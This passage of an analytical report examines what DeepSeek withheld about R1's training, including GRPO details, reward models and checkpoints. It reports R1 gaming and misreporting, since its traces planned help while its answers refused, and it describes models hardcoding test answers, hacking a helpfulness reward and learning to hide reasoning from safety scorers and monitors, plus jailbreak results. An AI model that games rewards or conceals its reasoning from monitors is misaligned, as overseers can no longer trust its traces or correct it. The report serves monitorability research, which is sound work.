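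The fine-tuning was also a large part of R1's training. It took roughly 12,600 to 18,900 updates, with 128 examples in a batch and two to three passes through the data. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, started at 0.00005. The last RL stage took 1,700 updates, and DeepSeek says it kept most of the settings from the first RL stage, where the learning rate was 0.000003. These figures make it likely that R1 acquired most of its reasoning style from the examples, though they don't measure changes in behaviour, and R1's scores on general requests rose sharply in the last RL stage.

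Comparing R1 with R1-Zero, whose traces nobody edited, helps only somewhat. If both models have a habit, R1 may still have learned it from Dev2's or V3's examples. If only R1 has it, the editing is just one of several possible causes. New datasets sampled from the finished R1 do not help separate these causes, because they reflect their combined effect.

### The pretraining corpus

R1 may have learned some of its reasoning during V3-Base's pretraining, before it was trained on any of these datasets. The pretraining corpus has more than 3,000 times as many tokens as the 800,000 examples. DeepSeek has released none of it, but says that it is mostly in Chinese and English and that the company did not intentionally add synthetic data.

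DeepSeek also says that the corpus included a great deal of mathematics and code, so V3-Base had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". By its account, RL worked because the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and RL identified the good ones and made them more likely. If so, some of the ways of reasoning that R1-Zero appears to have discovered had already been written down by people or other models, and RL selected them. Nobody outside the company can say how many.

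Some of the web pages contain answers by OpenAI's models, which makes this harder to judge. DeepSeek accepts that V3-Base may have acquired knowledge from other powerful models through these answers. It says it did not intentionally include synthetic OpenAI data in the cooldown, the final phase of pretraining. But it doesn't estimate how many such pages there were, and "a significant number" of answers could mean thousands or millions. A researcher with the corpus could search for the answers and check whether they share R1's habits, such as a certain way of refusing a request.

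DeepSeek addressed part of this concern in one experiment, applying RL to Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, so it could not have learned from o1's outputs. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, while Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. This is good evidence that RL can improve mathematical reasoning without text from an earlier reasoning model. The experiment doesn't show what V3-Base learned from its own corpus, and it measured accuracy rather than habits such as hiding the use of a hint.

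Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek no credit for explaining how it acquired its data, partly because the company doesn't say whether it crawled all the material itself or took some of it, such as the e-books, from existing public collections. The center also quotes DeepSeek's statement on a policy page that it licenses data from third parties. Those licences might cover the e-books, or they might concern other models.

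### Political words and insecure code

Withholding this data most clearly hinders researchers who have found a specific fault in R1 and want to know its cause. In November 2025, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The researchers ran the full-size model's weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not have caused the effect.

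They prepared 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's request, described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers added irrelevant phrases to this prompt, such as "for a financial institution" and "based in Tibet". They tried 121 combinations and sent every prompt five times, which produced 30,250 responses per model. Another language model rated the security of the code from 1 to 5. On 85 responses that a person had also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

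When the prompt had no added phrase, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about eight percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. In a separate test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community with a working sign-up form and an administration panel that anyone could open without logging in. Every repeated attempt had severe flaws, while the flaws in a comparable site for a football fan club were much milder.

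The Tibet figure alone is weak evidence. Each combination received 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 responses, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. Among 121 combinations, a gap that large could easily appear by chance. CrowdStrike also found that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code. This broader finding is more persuasive, but the company does not report which statistical test it used or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

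In a related result that is harder to attribute to chance, R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 wrote in its trace that the group was sensitive and that it would focus on the technical question, then set out a detailed plan, but its answer was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because no outside filter was present. These cases are relevant to safety because the trace did not predict the answer.

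CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish a cause, but it conjectures that DeepSeek may have added training to comply with Chinese rules, which require public AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". It suggests that R1 learned to associate the sensitive words with something negative, and that this association affected unrelated work. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately taught R1 to write insecure code.

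The web pages in V3-Base's corpus may also have linked these words with hostility or with poor code, and so may the safety training in the last RL stage. The refusals could even come from how DeepSeek assembled its general examples. If it kept refusals from V3's old fine-tuning data and had V3 write helpful-sounding traces to go before them, R1 would have learned to plan an answer and then refuse. This is a guess, but reading the examples would quickly confirm it or rule it out.

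CrowdStrike also tested the distilled Llama model with 70 billion weights and found largely the same biases, often in a more extreme form. DeepSeek trained that model only on the 800,000 examples, so the biases must have come from those examples unless the original Llama already had them. CrowdStrike compared R1 with a Western model of 70 billion weights but did not name it, so someone would still have to run the same prompts on the original Llama to check.

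If Llama turned out to be free of the biases, fine-tuning on the examples must have introduced them. The biases could still have originated in V3-Base, because Dev2 and V3, which generated many of the examples, were both trained from it. A researcher who had the examples could remove every one that contains the sensitive words and fine-tune Llama again, without needing the RL code or a reward model. If the biases disappeared, the removed examples had caused them. If they remained, the model must have learned them from text that never mentions Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, and a developer could not prevent them by filtering for those words.

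## The reinforcement learning code

A researcher can remove examples and fine-tune again to test what R1 learned by imitation, but testing what it learned from rewards would require the program that sampled its answers, scored them and changed its weights. DeepSeek did not release this program. It published the formula that the program follows and, in the later version of its paper, most of the settings. Two programs that follow the same formula can train models that behave differently, because the programmer must make many choices that the formula doesn't specify.

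### The GRPO objective

DeepSeek introduced the algorithm, GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), as a cheaper form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm. PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO does without this network and compares several answers to the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the objective, the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible, in a form equivalent to this:

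$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big)\right]$$

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},\qquad D_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}-1$$

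| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E | Average over the training questions and the sampled answers |
| θ | The model's weights |
| q, oᵢ | A question, and the i-th answer to it, including the reasoning trace |
| G | Number of answers sampled for each question |
| π_θ | The probability of an answer under the current model |
| π_old | Its probability under the copy of the model that wrote it |
| π_ref | Its probability under a frozen reference copy |
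| ρᵢ | How many times likelier the answer is now than when the model wrote it |
| rᵢ | The answer's reward |
| Aᵢ | The advantage: how far the reward lies above or below the group's mean, in standard deviations |
| ε | The clip ratio, which sets the limits that "clip" places on ρᵢ |
| Dᵢ, β | An estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference copy (the KL divergence), and the weight of the penalty for it |

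Clipping limits how much the model can learn from one batch of answers. With ε at 0.2, for example, once a correct answer is 1.2 times as likely as when the model wrote it, making it even more likely no longer raises the objective.

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer's is (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Other results give other advantages:

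| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 | Undefined (0 divided by 0) | Undefined (0 divided by 0) |

A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one. The programmer has to handle the division by zero in the last row, usually by setting the advantages to zero so that the model learns nothing from the question.

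### The settings DeepSeek published

The first preprint and the Nature article contain the same three equations, but the preprint gives no values for G, ε or β and doesn't explain what the reference copy is. Anyone trying to repeat the training in early 2025 might have used the values from *DeepSeekMath*, which the preprint cites. *DeepSeekMath* sets β to 0.04 and limits answers to 1,024 tokens. Guo and colleagues later revealed that R1-Zero's β was 40 times smaller, at 0.001, and that its answers could be at least 32 times as long.

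The table lists the later values. Its last column is for an experiment in which DeepSeek applied R1-Zero's method to Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller base model from Alibaba.

| Setting | R1-Zero | R1, first RL stage | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.000003 | 0.000002 |
| KL weight β | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Clip ratio ε | Unpublished | 10 | Unpublished |
| Answers per question G | 16 | 16 | 16 |
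| Questions per update | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Sampling temperature (randomness) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum tokens per answer | 32,768, then 65,536 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Updates before replacing the reference copy | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Total updates | 10,400 | Unpublished | Over 10,000 |

For R1's second RL stage, DeepSeek lowered the temperature to 0.7, because higher values made the text incoherent.

DeepSeek replaced the reference copy in the formula's penalty with the latest model every 400 updates, so the penalty limited how quickly R1-Zero changed but not how far it could end up from V3-Base. A reader of the preprint could easily have taken the reference copy to be V3-Base throughout, in which case the penalty would have held R1-Zero close to its base model.

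The clip ratio of 10 is harder to interpret. It sets the lower limit on ρᵢ at 1 − 10 = −9, which has no effect because a ratio of probabilities is never negative. Taken literally, the formula never clips a wrong answer, no matter how much training on one batch lowers its probability. Guo and colleagues call the clip ratio crucial and warn that a low value stops the model from learning from many tokens, while a high value can make training unstable.

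The effect of this setting also depends on whether the code clips whole answers, as in the printed formula, or single tokens, as in *DeepSeekMath*. If every token of a 5,000-token answer becomes 0.1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 148 times more likely. With ε at 10, a program that clips whole answers would stop learning from this answer if it was correct, while one that clips single tokens would keep learning from it because each token's change is far below the limit.

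### What the formula leaves open

DeepSeek's comparison of GRPO with PPO shows how much one setting can matter. In the supplement's test on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one PPO parameter at its usual default of 0.95, but nearly as well when DeepSeek raised that parameter to 1. The GRPO formula and the table of settings both omit several choices that could matter as much.

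Outsiders don't know whether DeepSeek's answer checker accepted 0.5 for 1/2, or an equation with its terms in a different order. When a checker rejects a correct answer, training makes the sound reasoning behind it less likely. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using a language model to rewrite questions so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new question asked for the sum of 11, 2 and 6. Projects also differ in whether they reward correct formatting. DeepSeek gave this reward the same weight as the reward for a correct answer, while *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) left it out because it can hinder exploration.

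DeepSeek's science questions are multiple choice, with four to eight options, which makes the answers easy to check but means that a random guess is rewarded 12.5% to 25% of the time. A trace that reaches the right answer by luck gets the same reward as one that derives it soundly.

DeepSeek published the number of questions in each subject, but not how it mixed them within a batch or whether the model saw easy ones first. The selection of questions can affect the result. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied RL to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, using R1-Zero's template, and found that the model's scores levelled off lower when the questions covered too narrow a range.

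The code must also handle answers that reach the maximum length, which usually break off before giving a result. It could score them as wrong, ignore them or penalize them separately, and DeepSeek doesn't say which option it chose. If the code scored them as wrong, training discouraged long attempts even when the reasoning was sound. Some of the jump in R1-Zero's response length after DeepSeek doubled the limit would then have come from cutting off fewer long attempts.

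### How averaging can make wrong answers longer

The printed formula treats each answer as a unit, but a program works with tokens and has to combine them somehow. The *DeepSeekMath* version gives every token its own probability ratio, averages over the tokens within each answer, and then averages over the answers. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, each update moves the weights in this direction:

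$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})$$

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and the term after the second sum is the change in the weights that would make the t-th token more likely, given the question and the tokens before it. The factor Aᵢ / |oᵢ| determines how strongly the update raises or lowers each token's probability.

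If a model gives two correct and two wrong answers to a question, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, each token of the short one receives a push of −1/100 and each token of the long one receives −1/1,000. Training therefore discourages the short wrong answer ten times as strongly per token, and over many updates the model's wrong answers tend to become longer. For correct answers of the same two lengths, the pushes are +1/100 and +1/1,000, so training favours the short one.

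Liu and colleagues identified this length bias and a second bias that comes from dividing by the standard deviation. With 16 answers per question, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half are correct and 0.24 when only one is, so the harder question gets about twice the weight. Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), doesn't divide by length or standard deviation.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from MATH, a set of school competition problems, once with standard GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. At first, answers grew longer in both runs as the rewards rose. With standard GRPO, they kept growing after the rewards had begun to level off, which Dr. GRPO prevented. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers much shorter on five mathematics benchmarks without reducing accuracy. This suggests that some of the growth in length in this model accompanied better reasoning and some came from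 the averaging.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found this bias in a fine-tuning method similar to GRPO. A model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer responses than one trained only on correct answers.

The size of the effect is disputed. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is not very significant in GRPO, because correct and wrong answers roughly balance within each update. According to the paper, the bias lengthens answers when accuracy is low and shortens them when accuracy is high. If so, it should have weakened or reversed as R1-Zero became more accurate. But R1-Zero's traces kept growing, which suggests that averaging was at most part of the cause.

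The bias also doesn't overturn every result obtained with GRPO. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers with training on wrong ones, repeated the comparison with Dr. GRPO, and found the same trends.

It isn't clear whether R1-Zero's training had the bias. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, so a program that followed it exactly would, before clipping, penalize every token of both wrong answers equally. But code often departs from the published formula. Liu and colleagues examined PPO in five open-source projects and found that all five divided by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers kept this division from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text block has the same length. According to the supplement, DeepSeek's program packed answers into fixed-length blocks, but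 the supplement doesn't specify whether the program averaged over the block, the answer or neither.

DeepSeek acknowledges that the algorithm can affect answer length. Its researchers note in the supplement that PPO applies its KL penalty to each token, which may implicitly penalise long answers and keep answers from growing longer, whereas GRPO adds the penalty separately.

The cause matters to anyone who wants to change the behaviour. If R1-Zero writes at great length when it is failing, it may have learned to persist because persistence sometimes succeeds, or its training may have penalised long failures too lightly. To get shorter traces that are easier to monitor, a developer would have to change the rewards in the first case, but perhaps only a line of code in the second.

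### DAPO and the missing details

The clearest complaint that DeepSeek had left out too much came in March 2025 from a team at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. In *DAPO*, they report applying plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B and scoring 30% on AIME 2024, where DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model. Since other groups had run into similar trouble, they suggested that the R1 paper might omit critical training details. They then added five changes one after another:

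| Version | AIME 2024 (% correct) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + penalise over-long answers gradually | 41 |
| + average over all tokens in the group | 42 |
| + replace questions whose answers are all correct or all wrong | 50 |
| DeepSeek's zero-RL model | 47 |

The first change stopped the program from punishing sound reasoning for being long. The second was meant to keep the model's answers to some questions from becoming nearly identical. With ε at 0.2, one batch can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to only 0.012, while the limit has practically no effect on a token already at 0.9. The team therefore raised the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability from 1.2 to 1.28, so that unlikely tokens could become common more quickly.

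The gradual penalty began at 16,384 tokens and reached its maximum at 20,480. The new averaging gave every token in a group the same weight, which removed the length bias. It added only one point, but the team found that it made training more stable and the growth in response length healthier. The last change, which made the biggest difference, was to keep sampling until each batch contained only questions with mixed results, because every advantage is zero when all the answers to a question earn the same reward.

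The finished system, also called DAPO, beat DeepSeek's score with half as many training steps. Because the team added the changes cumulatively, each gain may depend on the earlier changes.

These results show that choices outside the basic formula can be worth 20 points, but they don't show which details DeepSeek had left out. DAPO also trained only on math questions, while DeepSeek included code and science and allowed longer answers. The clip ratio may well have been one of the missing details, since DeepSeek later gave it as 10 for R1's first RL stage, far above the 0.2 that *DAPO* describes as the usual default. The DAPO team kept the lower limit at 0.8, warning that a looser one would drive some tokens' probabilities to zero. If DeepSeek's code followed the printed formula, its setting removed the lower limit altogether.

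### What the open frameworks can and cannot show

Researchers no longer need DeepSeek's code to train a model with GRPO. The DAPO team released 17,000 questions and its own code, which is built on an open framework called verl. Liu and colleagues published code that uses another framework, Oat. The frameworks slime and TRL also support this kind of training. Hugging Face maintains TRL and has separate GRPO scripts in its Open-R1 project.

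However, programs described as GRPO do not all compute the same thing. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that most RL libraries, including TRL, verl and slime, have adopted averaging over all tokens. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still averages within each answer and leaves out the KL penalty, which DeepSeek kept. A researcher who reports training "with GRPO" may therefore have trained with or without the length bias, depending on the library, its version and its settings.

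Matching R1-Zero's scores would not reveal DeepSeek's choices either. Using different questions, clipping limits and length limits, DAPO scored higher than DeepSeek's 32B model, so similar scores can come from quite different programs. *DAPO* also warns that small differences in data or settings can grow during RL and produce substantially different results. Two programs that produce equally accurate models might therefore produce different reasoning habits.

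Researchers can use the open frameworks to test whether the unknown choices affect a particular habit. They could train one base model several times, changing only the averaging, the clipping or the treatment of over-long answers, and measure how often each version fails to mention a hint it used. If the rate is about the same in every version, DeepSeek's missing code is probably not what prevents them from explaining that habit in R1. If the rate changes with the averaging rule, they would need to know which rule DeepSeek used.

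## The reward models and the pressure they put on reasoning traces

The end of R1's training depended on two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. DeepSeek withheld both, along with its training code, so even someone who had the code could not have repeated that part of the training. The safety model is the more serious loss because it scored R1's reasoning trace together with the answer. R1's visible reasoning was therefore trained to look harmless, and nobody outside DeepSeek can measure how strong that pressure was.

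### The rewards in the second RL stage

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the total reward as a sum of three terms:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

On reasoning questions, the program kept R1-Zero's rewards for accuracy and format. On general questions, it added a reward model's score to the format reward. DeepSeek had sorted the general questions into a helpfulness set and a safety set, and each answer got a score only from the model for its set. The language consistency reward applied to both kinds of question:

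$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the trace in the target language}}{\text{all words of the trace}}$$

| Reward | Questions | What it scored | Steps (of 1,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reasoning | Final answer | All |
| Format | All | Position of the tags | All |
| Language consistency | All | Trace | All |
| Helpfulness model | General, helpfulness set | Final summary (the text after the trace) | Last 400 |
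| Safety model | General, safety set | Trace and final summary | Last 400 |

DeepSeek prints the sum without weights and doesn't give the scale of the reward models' scores. But even small differences in reward can matter, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group. Suppose R1 answers a question correctly four times. Three traces are entirely in English and the fourth has 4% of its words in Chinese, so the language rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.96. The fourth answer's advantage is then −1.73, the same as a wrong answer would get among three correct ones.

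The same arithmetic applies to safety. If R1 refuses a dangerous request in all 16 of its answers, the refusals may be almost identical, and small differences in how the safety model scores the traces could then determine which answers become more likely.

### How DeepSeek built the two models

DeepSeek-V3 supplied the preferences used to train the helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek gave it a user's question and two candidate responses, and instructed it to write its own answer before judging which response was more helpful, relevant and concise. DeepSeek ran each comparison four times with the responses in random order, averaged the verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also matched the overall lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. This left 66,000 pairs. A high helpfulness score therefore means that V3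 would probably have favoured the answer, though users might not.

For the safety model, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under DeepSeek's safety guidelines. This model scores one response at a time instead of comparing two. DeepSeek has not published the guidelines or said who applied them.

DeepSeek applied the helpfulness reward model only to the final summary to minimise interference with the reasoning, so it was aware that a reward model could distort traces. It still applied the safety reward model to the whole response, to catch harmful content anywhere in it. That is a reasonable aim for a product that displays its traces, since a recipe for explosives is as usable in the trace as in the answer.

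DeepSeek's own tests confirm the risk. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports R1's results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, without the external filter that protects DeepSeek's online service. R1's safety score was 58% when the judge received only the final answer and 35% when it also received the trace. R1 did especially badly on requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, so the figures overstate the physical danger. But they also show that a good deal of objectionable material remained in the traces after 400 training steps with the safety model.

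### Why a harmless-looking trace may be less informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by some 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, gives the standard statement of the worry. When rewards depend only on the final answer, a model isn't penalised for writing in its trace that it intends to cheat, so a monitor (a program that reads traces and flags suspicious ones) can catch the intention. If the reward also depends on what the trace contains, the model can raise its score just as much by leaving harmful reasoning out of the trace as by no longer reasoning towards harm.

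Suppose R1's reasoning trace includes the idea of presenting a dangerous recipe as fiction, but R1 rejects the idea and refuses the request. A safety reward model might score this response below a refusal whose trace never mentions the idea. Training would then favour the second trace, although a monitor would learn more from the first about what R1 was inclined to do.

Restricting a reward model to the final summary still leaves some pressure on the reasoning trace. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training the answer to score well with a preference model can change the trace too. They also warn that showing traces to users creates pressure to make them "look safe". But they think supervising the reasoning might make a model reason more safely, and that a large gain in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability.

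OpenAI's approach differed from DeepSeek's, at least in principle. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the trace as "a private space" in which training does not penalize the model for the content of its reasoning. In two of the company's large RL runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. This result is reassuring about RL in general but is weak evidence about R1, whose traces were not private in this sense.

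### How strong the evidence is

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) reports that several earlier studies found that rewarding a model directly for satisfying a monitor can make its traces less useful for monitoring. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes a way to make traces more informative without feedback from a monitor, because such feedback would give the model a particular monitor to evade. R1's safety model provided this kind of feedback on the safety questions.

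The best evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI, which discovered that it had accidentally shown the traces to the models that graded responses in some of its RL training. It found no measurable loss of monitorability, and when it repeated the training of one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, the monitorability score again showed no effect. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis but noted that such tests could miss the loss of something rare. If a model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected traces and the grader marked down only those, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goals while its overall monitorability score stayed the same.

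OpenAI's graders merely had access to the traces, whereas DeepSeek intended its safety model to penalise harmful content in them. The pressure per trace was therefore probably stronger for R1, though the total may have been small. If DeepSeek kept its usual 32 questions per step, the last 400 steps covered 12,800 questions. Safety questions make up 12,000 of the 78,000 general questions and about 7% of the whole RL dataset. R1 would have met roughly 900 of them if DeepSeek drew from the whole dataset in proportion, or about 2,000 if it used only general questions. With 16 answers to each, the safety model scored perhaps 15,000 to 32,000 traces. Redwood Research says it is unclear how much weak pressure would damage monitorability, so this estimate can't settle whether R1 had enough.

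*Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) also reports a somewhat encouraging result from safety training that targets individual segments of a trace. After this training, GPT-4o judged that the answer followed consistently from the reasoning in 66.4% of responses, up from 52.8%. This improvement doesn't fully resolve the worry, because a sanitised trace can lead consistently to its answer and still omit what determined it.

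Pressure on the form of a trace seems less dangerous than pressure on its content. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared three methods of shortening traces on three reasoning models and reached the conclusion in its title. R1's language consistency reward also doesn't depend on what the trace means. Such rewards can still have odd side effects. The same paper mentions an earlier experiment in which models avoided a word-count penalty by reasoning in Chinese.

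Traces can also become less informative when training puts no pressure on them. In a code-repair experiment by Jia and colleagues, a model under standard RL learned to exploit the tests it could see, for example by hardcoding their answers, and by the end of training its traces almost never mentioned this. So if R1's traces leave something out, the safety model is not necessarily the cause.

The questions used in training also matter. Xiong and colleagues trained two small reasoning models, one of them the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, with rewards for accuracy and format only. When the models were trained on mathematics questions, monitorability, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.11 in the first 300 steps and then fell by 0.04. With instruction-following questions, it rose by 0.17 and then by another 0.03. DeepSeek introduced general instructions and the reward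 models at the same point in R1's training, so a change in R1's traces after that point could come from the new questions, the new rewards or both.

### DeepSeek's two experiments on its rewards

DeepSeek published one experiment on the helpfulness model and one on the language reward. It measured ability in both and monitorability in neither.

In the helpfulness experiment, DeepSeek trained a model on the helpfulness reward for about 700 steps. The reward kept rising while the model's success rate on Codeforces programming problems fell by at most eight percentage points. DeepSeek presents this as reward hacking, which is probably why it trained R1 with these rewards for so few steps. R1 shows no such decline. Its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029 during the second RL stage, when it also still received rule-based rewards for correct code.

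The result suggests that rewarding pleasing answers can change how well a model reasons, but the supplement doesn't report how the traces changed or include an equivalent experiment for the safety reward model. A model that hacked a safety reward might write reassuring traces before harmful answers, and its Codeforces score would not reveal this.

The language experiment is a proper causal test because DeepSeek trained the same model, a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen, with and without the language reward. Over about 5,000 steps, the reward kept the traces' language consistent, while the model trained without it gradually mixed languages more. The reward slightly lowered scores on programming problems and had no clear effect on mathematics.

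This experiment shows that the reward did what DeepSeek wanted in a small model, but not whether the traces became more or less faithful. A trace in one language is easier to follow, but if switching languages helped the model reason, the reward may have hidden part of the reasoning. Outsiders could investigate this without a reward model, since the 7-billion-parameter model and the formula are public. They would only have to decide how to count Chinese words and mathematical symbols, which the formula doesn't specify.

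### What the original models would make possible

With the safety reward model, a researcher could directly measure the pressure on traces. They could pair each of R1's refusals of harmful requests with a frank trace and a bland one, then compare the model's scores for the two versions. If the bland version scored higher on average, the safety model rewarded concealment. If the scores were equal, much of the worry about R1 would disappear. The test would require no training and far less computing power than another RL run.

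The researcher could also check whether the safety model scores some kinds of unsafe answers as safe. DeepSeek tested R1 with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Without the external filter, jailbreaks raised R1's rate of unsafe responses from 25.2% to 85.9%, while V3's rose only from 17.6% to 36.4%. The safety model may have scored jailbroken answers as safe, or it may have scored them correctly but R1's training included too few of them. The researcher could tell which by running the safety model on those answers.

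The safety model may also have missed unsafe content in long traces. DeepSeek trained it with the same settings as the helpfulness model, which would include a limit of 8,192 tokens per text, but R1's responses can be several times longer. *Beyond Safe Answers* suggests that a single score for long reasoning may not reflect an unsafe passage within it. Most general requests produce much shorter traces, so this may have mattered only occasionally.

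Repeating the last 400 steps without the safety model would also require the training code, the questions, the helpfulness model and the checkpoint from step 1,300. Removing the safety model would change R1's answers as well as its traces, so a better comparison would include a run in which the safety model scored only the final summary. Any difference between that run and the original would come from scoring the trace. Researchers could test for such a difference using *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which released most of OpenAI's datasets for measuring monitorability and the code for the metric.

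### What a substitute could establish

Researchers can already run this comparison with a replacement for the safety model. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes RL in which the reward is the probability that a guard model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, assigns to "safe". Public guard models are fairly good at judging traces. On *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for this task, YuFeng-XGuard-8B had an F1 score (which reflects both false alarms and misses) of 84.26% on traces and 86.11% on final responses.

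R1's distilled Qwen models would be a good place to start. Like Dev3, they learned from the 800,000 examples, and DeepSeek never trained them against its safety model. A researcher could train two copies with the same guard model, scoring the whole response for one and only the final answer for the other. *Chain of Risk* (2026) scores traces and answers separately on 20 safety principles, and its method could be used to check whether harmful content had disappeared from both or only from the traces. Varying the number of training steps would show how much pressure it takes to change the traces.

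Such an experiment could show that this kind of training can make an R1-style model less frank, or that it usually does not, but it could not show what happened to R1. RL tends to exploit the scorer's particular mistakes, and two safety models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes.

The closest available substitute would use the prompt V3 uses to review conversations in DeepSeek's online service, which the supplement prints in full, including 11 safety standards. A researcher could use V3 to label new responses by these standards and train a safety model on the labels. But DeepSeek doesn't say that it used the same standards for its own 106,000 labels. The standards require compliance with local policies and discourage "explaining the significance of cults", a term the Chinese government applies to Falun Gong. A safety model trained on them might penalise answers that an ordinary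 guard model would accept.

This could help explain R1's refusals to write code for Falun Gong. It probably doesn't explain the whole pattern CrowdStrike found, because the distilled Llama model showed largely the same biases without any training against the safety model.

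## Intermediate checkpoints and the origin of self-correction

DeepSeek withheld the checkpoint a researcher would need to repeat the last 400 steps of R1's training, along with every intermediate checkpoint from R1-Zero's training. The R1-Zero checkpoints matter even more, because DeepSeek's best-known claim about how a reasoning disposition formed depends on measurements from the middle of that run. The claim is that R1-Zero learned to stop and recheck its work without any examples to imitate.

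### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek illustrates the claim with a response from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The model has to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. It squares both sides twice and gets a fourth-degree equation. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and returns to the original equation. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as an aha moment for the researchers too.

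The printed extract ends soon afterwards. The model begins its second attempt by squaring both sides again, but the extract doesn't show whether it had made a mistake or whether it reached the right answer. The example shows that R1-Zero went back over its work, but not that this helped.

DeepSeek also counted how often R1-Zero used words that indicate reflection. Three experts each suggested words, which the researchers merged into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count rose gradually during training to five to seven times its initial level. But R1-Zero hardly used "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it far more after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages.

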